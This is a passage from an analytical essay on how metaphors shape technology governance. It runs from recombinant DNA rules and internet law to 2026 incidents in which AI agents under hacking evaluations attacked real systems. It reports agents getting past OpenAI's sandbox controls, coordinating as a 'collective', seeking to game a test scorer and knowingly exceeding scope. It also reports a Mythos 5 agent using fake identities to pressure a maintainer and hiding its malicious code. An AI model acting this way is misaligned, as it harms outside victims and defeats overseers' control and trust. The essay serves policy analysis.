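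The Asilomar scientists had said that protection should be strictest at first and change as they learned more. Participants at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, posed no serious hazard of turning into a dangerous intestinal microbe. The NIH revised its guidelines in December 1978 and added a procedure for further changes. In January 1980 it lowered the physical requirements for some work with K-12, which about 80 percent of studies used. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts. In April 1981 the advisory committee had discussed a proposal to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code, but in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

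This case meets the first two conditions. Scientists worried about escape before they wrote the rules, and the Asilomar statement discusses how to limit and monitor it. But the case fails the third condition, because the literal hazard explains the rules better than any metaphor. A prison metaphor suggests thicker walls, but the scientists most valued changing the organism so that it could not survive outside the laboratory. They also had existing practice to copy. The high-risk level used facilities designed for very infectious microbes, and Brenner had recommended graded risk categories to a British working party before Asilomar, according to *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material*.

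Fear of outside control may help explain why the scientists agreed at all. On the third evening, lawyers warned them about negligence suits and suggested the secretary of labor might gain authority over their research. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to show they could finish the job themselves.

### The same research as a city health problem

In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, and local activists presented recombinant DNA as a danger to the health of a crowded city. At the hearings Vellucci talked about sewers that overflowed into the Charles River, where he had once seen millions of dead fish. The city council used its public health powers to impose a three-month moratorium and set up a review board of residents, including clerical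 workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. The board's January 1977 report went beyond the national NIH guidelines.

When the problem was described differently, different people made decisions about the same research, and the rules were stricter. But Vellucci had other reasons to act. He had often picked fights with Harvard, and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. The description may also have been chosen because public health was one of the city's legal powers. It was more a frame than a metaphor, because sewers do connect a laboratory to its neighbours.

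In a 1982 accident, a technician at Biogen, a biotechnology company in Cambridge, poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The bacteria got out of the laboratory only because a person let them out. Biogen said they were not dangerous, but its president still took water samples from the sewers.

Vellucci's frame did not drive the industry away. Scheffler argues that companies came to prefer places with local rules because the rules made public objections more predictable. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules.

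### Scientists or technology as the agent

*CRISPR as agent* (Ceccarelli, 2018) compares the 1974 letter with a 2015 essay on the gene-editing technique CRISPR, also published in *Science*. Berg and David Baltimore are the first two names on both, and each text asks scientists to hold back from some uses of a new technique and ends with four recommendations. But in the 1974 letter, scientists "construct", "create" and "join" DNA, and only the opening sentence treats the technology as an agent. In the 2015 essay, the technology "offers", "provides" and "enables". Ceccarelli argues that such language makes the technology's development seem inevitable and discourages scientists from thinking they can control it.

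This is close to what the fourth condition requires. Yet both texts led to an international meeting, so the two cases had the same early result. Ceccarelli analysed the texts and did not measure their effect on scientists. Verbs like "enables" are also so common that readers may hardly notice them, and Hou and colleagues found that describing AI with human-like verbs had almost no effect.

### The internet as a place, a highway and a newspaper

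Lawyers and officials have used many metaphors for the internet. In the Institute for Law & AI's survey, Maas quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof on what three of them imply. A "web" seems to grow by itself and be beyond regulation. An "information superhighway" sounds like public infrastructure that the federal government pays for and regulates. "Cyberspace" could be a new frontier or another territory with property rights and state control.

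Governments do not always follow the policy a metaphor implies. American politicians talked about the "information superhighway" throughout the early 1990s, which suggested a public network. The metaphor may have helped to win attention and research money, but in 1995 the government retired the publicly funded network at the core of the American internet and left its role to commercial networks.

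It is easier to trace a metaphor's influence on court decisions, because judges publish their reasons. In 2003, the Supreme Court of California decided *Intel v. Hamidi*. Intel had sued Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, for trespass after he sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 employees. He had not broken through any security, and the emails had not damaged or disrupted the company's computers.

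Under trespass law, someone who walks onto another person's land without permission is a trespasser even if they do no harm, but someone who interferes with another person's movable property, such as a van, is generally liable only if they damage it or deprive the owner of its use. Hamidi had therefore trespassed if Intel's mail system was like land, but not if it was like a van.

Intel won in the lower courts. In a brief supporting Intel, the law professor Richard Epstein urged the supreme court to treat computer servers like land. The majority traced this argument partly to the familiar metaphor of the internet as a physical space, as in "cyberspace" and email "addresses". They replied that people also call the internet a "net" and a "web", and that "metaphor is a two-edged sword". The court ruled for Hamidi, four to three. A dissenting judge kept the spatial metaphor and compared Hamidi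 to someone who enters a private office mailroom, takes over the mail cart and drops leaflets on 30,000 desks.

This case comes closer to passing the test than any other here. The image was in use before the ruling, and the judges discussed it openly. Their decisions can also be compared, because they had the same facts and law in front of them. A judge who pictured private premises sided with Intel, while judges who rejected that image sided with Hamidi. The case is weakest on the third condition, because a judge who already cared more about property than about open communication might have preferred both the mailroom comparison and a ruling for Intel.

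An earlier case also suggests that the image alone did not decide the result. In 2000 a federal judge in California barred the company Bidder's Edge from searching the auction site eBay with automated programs, and compared eBay to an auction house with limited seating. The majority in the Hamidi case distinguished the two disputes by the burden on the computers. Bidder's Edge was using some of eBay's capacity, and the site could have slowed if many others had copied its methods.

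Maas reports that in the mid-2000s, American courts tended to compare search engines to newspaper editorials when analysing disputes about censorship by search engines. The comparison favours the search company, since the US constitution protects a newspaper's right to choose what it prints. Maas describes a similar choice of analogy for chatbots. A 1996 law protects online services from liability for what other people post. A chatbot's maker may share some of that protection if judges compare the chatbot to a search engine, but may be liable for what it writes if they see it as a creator of content. Analogies can have this much influence because the law already attaches consequences to each category.

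The best-known example outside the courts is American commanders' description of cyberspace as a "domain" of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. The Regulatory Review, summarising Maas, says that this helped justify a military role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. But William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that a 2008 breach of military networks had been a turning point in American cyberdefence. Worry about further breaches might have led the government to create the command even without the metaphor. There is no comparable country that faced the same attacks and used another metaphor, so this case shows only that the metaphor accompanied the decision and perhaps made it easier to defend.

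### Soviet tools and American thinking machines

Metaphor seems to have had a much larger effect in the Soviet Union. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigns against American ideas attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the analogy between humans and machines. According to Maas, the view that computers were "tools to think with" and not "thinking machines" came to dominate Soviet science. Researchers turned to managing large, complex systems instead of trying to build machines that think like people. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise "artificial intelligence" as a label until 1987.

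From 1983 to 1993, the US military research agency DARPA spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative in pursuit of "machines that think".

Soviet hostility to cybernetics came before the later research choices, and critics explicitly attacked the man-machine analogy. But the same campaigns also attacked genetics and linguistics, so the analogy was only one of their objections. The hostility also did not hold back early Soviet computers, because the state and the military wanted them and strongly supported building them despite the official dislike of "thinking machines".

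The original hostility to cybernetics cannot by itself explain a delay that lasted until 1987, because Soviet scientists won official acceptance for the field after Stalin's death in 1953, and the Communist Party's programme of 1961 endorsed it. Habits and institutions from the 1950s may have survived, though. Soviet planners also had their own reasons to want computers for managing the economy.

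Comparing the two countries does not isolate the metaphor's effect, because they differed in wealth, access to electronics, politics and the organisation of research. The American programme also had an obvious rival explanation, since Japan had announced a large project on intelligent computers shortly before and American officials feared falling behind. The two images most plausibly helped direct researchers towards different questions, but this comparison cannot show how much they contributed.

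### Blinding lasers, landmines and "killer robots"

Maas reports an argument that emphasizing vivid injuries helped the campaigns against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines more than it helped the campaign against "killer robots", weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision. Images of wounds frame the issue but aren't metaphors, because they show real or expected injuries. The term "killer robot" is more metaphorical because it describes a weapon as a murderer.

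Both earlier campaigns ended in treaties, a 1995 ban on lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and a 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines. The injuries were part of the public case for each. But the laser ban required armies to give up little, because they had not yet widely used blinding lasers and could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Mines had already injured large numbers of civilians, so campaigners could point to victims as well as to the fear of injury. Even so, the United States, Russia and China did not join the mine treaty.

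Autonomous weapons are harder to portray in this way. A wound looks the same whether the drone chose its own target or a pilot aimed it. The objection is about who made the decision, which a photograph of an injury cannot show. Lawyers also disagree about the right comparison. Maas lists analogies with ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals in combat, each with different consequences under the laws of war. Treating the system as a weapon makes the people who use it responsible for the result, while treating it as a combatant seems to move some of that responsibility to the machine.

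Governments discussed AI "killer robots" at the United Nations for more than a decade. Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed launching them. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to draft a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the governments did not commit to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

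The campaign's wording does not explain this outcome well. About 100 countries supported legally binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), so the campaign had not failed to persuade governments in general. The United States, Russia and Israel, all major arms producers, opposed such rules. ABC News reports that the talks took place under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement.

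The consensus rule is also only a partial explanation, because the same convention banned blinding lasers under the same rule. The mine ban came from separate negotiations, which supporters began after talks under the convention failed to produce a ban. The biggest difference between the cases of lasers and autonomous weapons was how much the major military powers wanted to keep the weapon. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could probably get a treaty if they also negotiated outside the convention, but the countries most able to build the weapons might not sign it.

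### Which cases pass

| Case | Came before the decision | Used in the reasoning | Rival explanations weaker | Similar case went differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape, in the recombinant DNA rules | Yes | Yes, literally | No | No good comparison |
| Public health, in Cambridge | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly: national rules were milder |
| The internet as a place, in *Intel v. Hamidi* | Yes | Yes, by both sides | Unclear | Yes, between judges in one case |
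| Cyberspace as a military domain | Yes | Yes | No | No good comparison |
| Computers as tools or thinking machines | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, but the countries differed greatly |
| Vivid injury, against lasers and mines | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Partly: the weapons differed |
| "Killer robots", up to November 2026 | Yes | Unclear | No | Partly: the weapons differed |

None of these cases clearly meets all four conditions. *Intel v. Hamidi* comes closest, but the majority recognized the metaphor and rejected it. Cambridge is good evidence that a frame can help decide who has authority over a technology, although Vellucci's politics may have mattered as much. In the military and Soviet cases, metaphors accompanied decisions and may have helped people justify them. The recombinant DNA rules are mainly evidence about a real hazard. In the weapons campaigns, vivid injuries probably helped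 win support, but the interests of the major powers explain more of the difference between the treaties of the 1990s and the agreement of 2026.

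## How the AI security incidents of 2026 were described

Journalists used much the same words for three sets of AI security incidents in 2026 that differed in an important respect. In each, an organisation was testing how well AI agents could hack, and the agents attacked real systems that had nothing to do with the test. The difference was in how the agents got internet access. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had tried to cut its agents off from the internet, but they got past its controls. Anthropic thought its tests had no internet connection, but a wrong setting had left one open. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had deliberately turned internet access on.

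### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking problems. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agent worked in a sandbox, where it could install software through a service on OpenAI's network. OpenAI did not intend it to reach the public internet or communicate with other agents. The company had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products so that it could measure what the models could do.

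OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents found ways around these controls. From 8 July they exchanged messages on an improvised message board and went online, where they found exposed login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July they used those credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on dozens of its servers and obtain some private data. Agents also broke further into OpenAI's research network, until a security alert there on 19 July led the company to investigate.

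The most detailed evidence about motive comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which record the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

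Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with such tasks looked for a way to fool the automated scorer instead. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked.

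Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60 percent of the agents, and to find solutions or records for about 30 percent. OpenAI had never turned on the check that worried the agents, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

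The day after OpenAI disclosed its role, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents intended to steal the answers to their test. This was partly true, and in August OpenAI still described looking up solutions as a primary driver of the incident. The two investigations differ in emphasis, but neither found that the agents were trying to gain their freedom.

But the agents' aims spread beyond their own tasks. Sixty-six of the 100 showed a general interest in obtaining credentials or shared computing resources. OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their own test and began collecting access that might be useful to the "collective", their name for the agents on the message board. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others.

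The agents also knew they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that its user had authorised it to attack only the test server. Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

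These findings have limits. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and they did not have time to check in detail how it classified motives. They could not question the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Almost all their transcripts date from 7 to 13 July, so their account of motive does not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own network.

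### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases, and the company disclosed a fourth on 9 September. In all four, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but not which systems it could attack to find the flag. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests had noticed that the internet connection was open.

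- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
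- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and surroundings, and an alignment failure is a failure to make a model behave as its developers intend. The company emphasised that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape and had believed the real systems were part of the exercise.

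Anthropic revised this judgement in September. It now thought that Claude had been reckless in pursuing its task and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which Anthropic called biased reasoning. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the transcript were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system.

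The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it first appeared, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. Anthropic still found no evidence in any of the incidents that Claude had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task, worked with other agents or hidden what it did. However, the company was assessing its own product, and it studied the fourth incident in less depth than the others. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

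### The UK institute's test

AISI ran 122 trials of seven models in late July. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the trials, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them.

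In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. In some trials, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task's limits. This did not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in trials where they had the information they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because AISI had not thought that models with safety training needed that instruction.

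In August, AISI could not determine how far the agent had understood that its targets were real. In October, its paper *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* described replays of the scenario. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

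### Where "escape" fits

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access the tester intended | None | None | Open |
| Access at the start | Blocked, apart from installing software | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What agents did | Got past the controls, then broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own network | Broke into outside organisations' systems | Tried to plant malicious code and deceived people |
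| Main purpose, according to investigators | To learn how the test was scored, or find solutions | To complete the test | To complete the test |
| Did agents break through a barrier to get online? | Yes | No | No |

"Escape" fits the OpenAI incident in the computer-security sense, because the agents got past a limit the company had set. In July, Anthropic drew the same distinction between OpenAI's models, which had escaped isolation, and its own, which had used "an open path". AISI said its incident was "not a case of a model escaping".

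Even in the OpenAI incident, most of the rest of the prison story does not fit. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to escape. The model was probably never inside the sandbox either. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as computers that carry out a model's actions, so the agents' commands got out while the model could keep running where it was. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. On 12 July, in the middle of the attack, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. If so, the agents could still be shut down after their commands had left the sandbox, unlike a prisoner who has escaped the guards' control.

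The escape story also leaves out what OpenAI's staff knew. A team at the company had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet in late May. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that a security alert on 27 June led staff to agents working on ExploitGym, and that on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Containment had failed, but people still had enough control to end the run and chose not to. That control was not guaranteed to last, since by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

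For policy, the bigger problem with "escape" is that a rule requiring companies to report only escapes would cover the OpenAI incident but miss the other two. Yet real organisations lost data or credentials in Anthropic's tests, and a real person was the target of deception in AISI's.

### "Breakout" and "rogue" in the headlines

Many journalists used the same vocabulary for all three. In headlines, CNBC wrote that OpenAI's models "broke out of training environment", and ABC7 wrote that OpenAI's technology "acted on its own", according to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. "Broke out" is fair, although the agents were being tested, not trained. "Acted on its own" is true in that no person ordered the attack, but it leaves out the people who set an often impossible hacking task and turned off safeguards.

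News outlets applied "rogue" even more broadly, to incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). TechSpot wrote that Anthropic's models "went rogue" in the same paragraph that included the company's own phrase, "failure of operational security". Scientific American used the headline *AI agents went rogue again* for AISI's test. By 10 August, the subheading of Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* referred to "troubling escapes" in the plural.

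Other writers made an organisation the subject of the sentence. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, said it was AISI "who accidentally attacked other companies". This wording makes clear who ran the test, but a reader would not guess from it that an agent had invented people to deceive a stranger. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the July attack "OpenAI's cyberattack", which could suggest that the company had ordered it. Axios' headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) avoids both problems. It describes what people at the company knew, which requires no theory of what the agents were. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* also works well because it identifies the maker, the model, the people affected and the setting, with no metaphor beyond "targeted".

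These examples show the range of wording but not how common each kind was.

### Do these words excuse companies?

Several critics argue that "rogue" and "escape" shift responsibility from companies to software. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, Anika Collier Navaroli compares the agents to a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after learning on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and room number, which nobody would call escaping containment. She argues that when journalists borrow companies' human-like language, they help hide the flaws that people designed into the systems. She also cites the Associated Press's September advice to journalists to explain what a system does, who built it and whom it could affect, and to avoid suggesting that it thinks or wants.

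The advice is useful, but the comparison with the child fits Anthropic's and AISI's incidents, where the connection was open, better than OpenAI's. The child used a password that worked as the hotel intended, whereas OpenAI's agents defeated controls, used other people's credentials and took over parts of another company's systems. The comparison also works against its purpose, because Navaroli partly attributes the child's success to "a ton of motivation".

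Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects to the word "rogue" because it implies that the agents independently decided to do something prohibited. He was writing mainly about later disclosures that OpenAI's agents had hacked into outside databases, including Australian government ones, after failing to gather information in ordinary ways. He infers from the company's statements that nobody had restricted the agents from doing so, and says the word lets OpenAI avoid its responsibility to set limits.

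Higgins may be right about some of those cases, but his argument does not extend to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had tried to block internet access, the instructions allowed only one way into the target, and agents wrote that what they were doing was out of scope. The agents therefore did something prohibited, as Higgins's own definition requires. It is harder to say whether they decided "independently", because no human chose the target, but agents pressed one another to take part and OpenAI's training had shaped how they all behaved.

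Archer (2026) raises a more philosophical objection in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay for the magazine Noema written with Nobel Suhendra, an Oxford student. They argue that a truly general intelligence would question its plan when evidence from the world showed it to be absurd, whereas language models can only extend a story already under way. They conclude that the models' apparent rebellion reflects a limit on their intelligence, though it is still a real danger.

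The claim that AI models cannot question a plan is too strong, though much of the evidence fits it. OpenAI's agents kept up an elaborate attack for days to satisfy a check that did not exist, and Mythos 5 explained away one sign after another that it was on the real internet. But some of OpenAI's agents recognised the attack as unethical and left, and one vetoed another's plan to email a researcher because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). Anthropic's research model also stopped once it decided its target was real. Models seem able to question a plan but do so unreliably, which is an argument for not relying on their judgement.

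Critics reasonably fear that such words excuse companies, but they have not shown that the words have this effect on readers. In the experiments on blame, people who blamed a machine more did not always blame its makers or managers less.

The law gives a better reason for concern about claims that an AI acted alone. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, pointed out to Straight Arrow News that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly. A company that says its AI acted alone is also saying that nobody at the company knowingly did the hacking. Describing models as dangerously capable can also advertise them. Hutchins dismissed OpenAI's first statement as a public relations announcement first and an apology second.

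### What purely mechanical wording hides

Avoiding all talk of purpose can mean missing a fault in the model itself, and Anthropic's change of mind is the clearest example. In July the company described its incidents mainly as an operational failure, with the fault in a connection that people were responsible for. This is close to how the critics would like such events described. It was true, and Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline. But in later experiments the company found a second fault, in how Mythos 5 treated evidence that it might be hurting someone. Closing the connection would not have fixed that fault, and in AISI's test, where the connection was open on purpose, the same model behaved even more deceptively.

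OpenAI also called its agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The record supports this wording, although it is not neutral, since a developer might prefer to blame a model rather than its own staff. In early July, OpenAI blocked one route that the agents had used, revoked their credentials and rebuilt the service that held their message board. By 8 July, agents had found another way online and built a new board. If the problem had been an ordinary software bug, closing the gap would have ended it. A system that searches for any route to a result is likely to find the next gap, and security staff who know this will look for that gap before they restart the test.

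This is why METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious misbehaviour and how training produced them, as The Decoder reported in July. The quotation marks are sensible, because a motive here can mean just the result a system's reasoning and actions consistently aim at, whether or not the system feels anything. Someone can say a chess program is trying to win without believing that it would enjoy winning.

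However, statements about purpose need better evidence than a system's own explanations. Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. When the company later tested an automated monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning also led the monitor to conclude that the environment was a simulation. Changing the evidence and checking whether the behaviour changes, as Anthropic did in September, is a much stronger test.

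Critics can accept that the agents pursued a goal and still hold the developer responsible. OpenAI traced part of the agents' conduct to its own training. Attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training then rewarded this behaviour. The company had produced the agents' persistence, much as a carmaker produces faulty brakes.

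### Which description each response relied on

| Response | Main description | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Greg Casar, July | A dangerous technology without outside checks | Compulsory independent testing and disclosure, international co-operation |
| Anthropic, July | An open connection and insufficient monitoring | Check connections, watch tests as they run, set clearer limits |
| AISI, August | A persistent agent with too much access | Narrower internet access, live monitoring, solvable tasks |
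| OpenAI, August | Broken isolation, misaligned agents and missed warnings | Stronger sandboxes, new training, faster escalation |
| Anthropic, September | Biased reasoning and recklessness | New tests and training aimed at both |
| State of California, November | A company with inadequate safeguards | A lawsuit |

The National (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had "somehow escaped" and quoted Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, who called the news extremely alarming. His quoted proposals, independent testing and compulsory disclosure, do not depend on the idea of escape and would make just as much sense for a faulty medicine. The Fortune article connected escape to regulation more directly. It described models that "escaped" and presented the incident as a reason to regulate. This at least shows that the word does not always serve companies' interests.

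OpenAI described the incident in several ways, each with its own remedy. It promised more isolated sandboxes because agents had got past its controls. Because the agents were misaligned, it began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Staff had missed early signs, so it wrote clearer rules about who must respond to an alert, and it now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a severe problem within 30 minutes. It also paused some training of its newest models. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and said that AI systems must remain under "meaningful human control". The second phrase treats AI as an agent, since people do not usually speak of keeping a tool under human control, but it does not commit anyone to a particular rule.

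The company's president was less specific, calling the attack "indicative of the times we are in" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A reader could take that to mean that nobody in particular was responsible.

AISI rejected the word "escape" but still decided it needed stronger containment. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and says that good containment should not depend on a model keeping to its limits. The biologists at Asilomar used similar reasoning when they graded their laboratories by hazard, and neither group needed to assume that what it was containing wanted to get out.

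California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported the case under the headline *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, which treats the incident as a failure by the company. Describing the agents as unpredictable rogues would weaken this argument, because a company can more easily deny that it should have foreseen something unprecedented. Any metaphor will probably matter less to the case than the alerts in May and June and OpenAI's finding that its usual monitoring, had it been running, would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. The state's claims remain allegations until a court rules on them.

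None of this shows that wording caused any of the responses. They all came after the attack, which would have alarmed officials even if it had been described plainly. Anthropic's remedies changed along with its description between July and September, but new experiments explain both changes. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on AI policy, argues that little about the Hugging Face attack was new and asks why it impressed policymakers when earlier incidents had not. Vivid words such as "escaped containment", which the essay itself uses, may have contributed, as may the scale of the attack, the fact that it hit another company, and OpenAI's decision to publicise it.

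### A headline rewritten

The Philadelphia Inquirer's headline was "OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue". "Blamed" usefully signals that this was the company's explanation. But the headline does not say what access the models had, whom they hacked or what they were trying to do, and "rogue" fills the gap with a suggestion of rebellion. A more informative version would be:

> OpenAI's AI agents got past its internet block and hacked Hugging Face, apparently for clues to a test's scoring

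Readers learn from "its internet block" that the agents had no permission to go online and that the failed barrier was OpenAI's. "Got past" and "hacked" describe what the agents did without implying that they wanted to be free. "Apparently" is needed because the evidence of purpose comes from transcripts that another AI sorted. On 22 July, the Inquirer could accurately have printed this headline only as far as "Hugging Face", because METR did not publish its findings until five weeks later.

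## Tool and agent as guides to controlling AI

Critics of the word "rogue" usually want people to describe AI as a tool. Security staff who expect an AI system to keep looking for gaps in its limits are treating it as an agent. The two descriptions conflict less than their supporters suggest, because those who prefer "tool" are mainly concerned with who is responsible for what the system does, and those who prefer "agent" with predicting it.

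### The case for "tool"

The historian Yuval Noah Harari told a television audience that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, defends the opposite view. The argument for "tool" runs as follows:

1. People make AI systems and decide where to use them.
2. AI is a tool, and a tool has no aims of its own.
3. Responsibility for what AI does, and control over it, therefore lie with its makers and users.

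The first premise is true. Margaryan supports the second with a demanding definition of agency, which requires forethought, intention and the ability to regulate and reflect on one's own conduct. She says machines currently lack these. Her claim is debatable for forethought, since some AI systems can plan a software project and revise the plan when a step fails. She also writes that AI should remain firmly under human control. That is a goal, and we cannot infer from a premise about what AI is that people have achieved it.

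People can be held responsible for harm caused by an AI even if it has aims of its own. Employees have their own aims, yet in many countries an employer must pay for harm that an employee does in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Animals have aims too, and in English law the keeper of a tiger is generally liable for injuries it causes, even if the cage was secure. The Institute for Law & AI lists "animal" as a separate analogy for AI, describing something that can act on its own to some extent but lacks full human competence.

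Employers are responsible for what their employees do largely because they assign the work, profit from it and can supervise it. The same is true of a company that deploys an AI agent. Making the agent would not be enough by itself to create this responsibility, since parents don't answer for the crimes of their adult children. But courts sometimes excuse an employer when the employee's act had too little to do with the job, and a company could make the same argument about an agent that attacked a stranger's servers. The victim of an employee can still sue the employee, but nobody can sue an AI agent, so this excuse would leave the victim with nothing.

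The conclusion about control does depend on the second premise. When a tiger escapes from its enclosure, the zoo is still responsible for it but no longer controls it. Similarly, if an AI system pursues a result in ways that nobody chose, its owner may be fully responsible but unable to stop it in time.

Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, worries that the more people humanise AI, the more easily its creators can dodge responsibility. The experiments on blame only partly support this fear. A clear rule also offers better protection than a choice of metaphor. In written evidence quoted at a UK Parliament committee hearing, a government department stated that organisations deploying AI "remain accountable for discriminatory outputs", a rule that applies whichever metaphor people use for the system.

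### The case for "agent"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. A person taking the physical stance uses the thing's material and the laws of physics. A person taking the design stance assumes the thing will work as its designers intended, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do. A person taking the intentional stance, which Dennett explained most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), works out what the thing ought to believe given its situation and ought to want given its purpose, and then what it would do as a result.

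A chess program shows why the third method is useful. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from the electric currents in the computer or by working through its code by hand, but a decent player can often predict it by assuming that the program "wants" to win and "knows" the rules. The same method works on a thermostat, which "wants" the room at 20 degrees, but it adds nothing because the mechanical account is just as good and nearly as short. This suggests treating a system as having goals when that predicts its behaviour better than a mechanical account that people can use.

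An engineer can test whether an AI system meets this standard by first blocking its usual route to a result. A simple mechanical account predicts that the system will fail or repeat itself, while a goal-based account predicts that it will look for another route. If the engineer then provides the result by legitimate means, the goal-based account predicts that the system will stop taking detours. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found another way online after the company had blocked one, which matches the goal-based account's first prediction.

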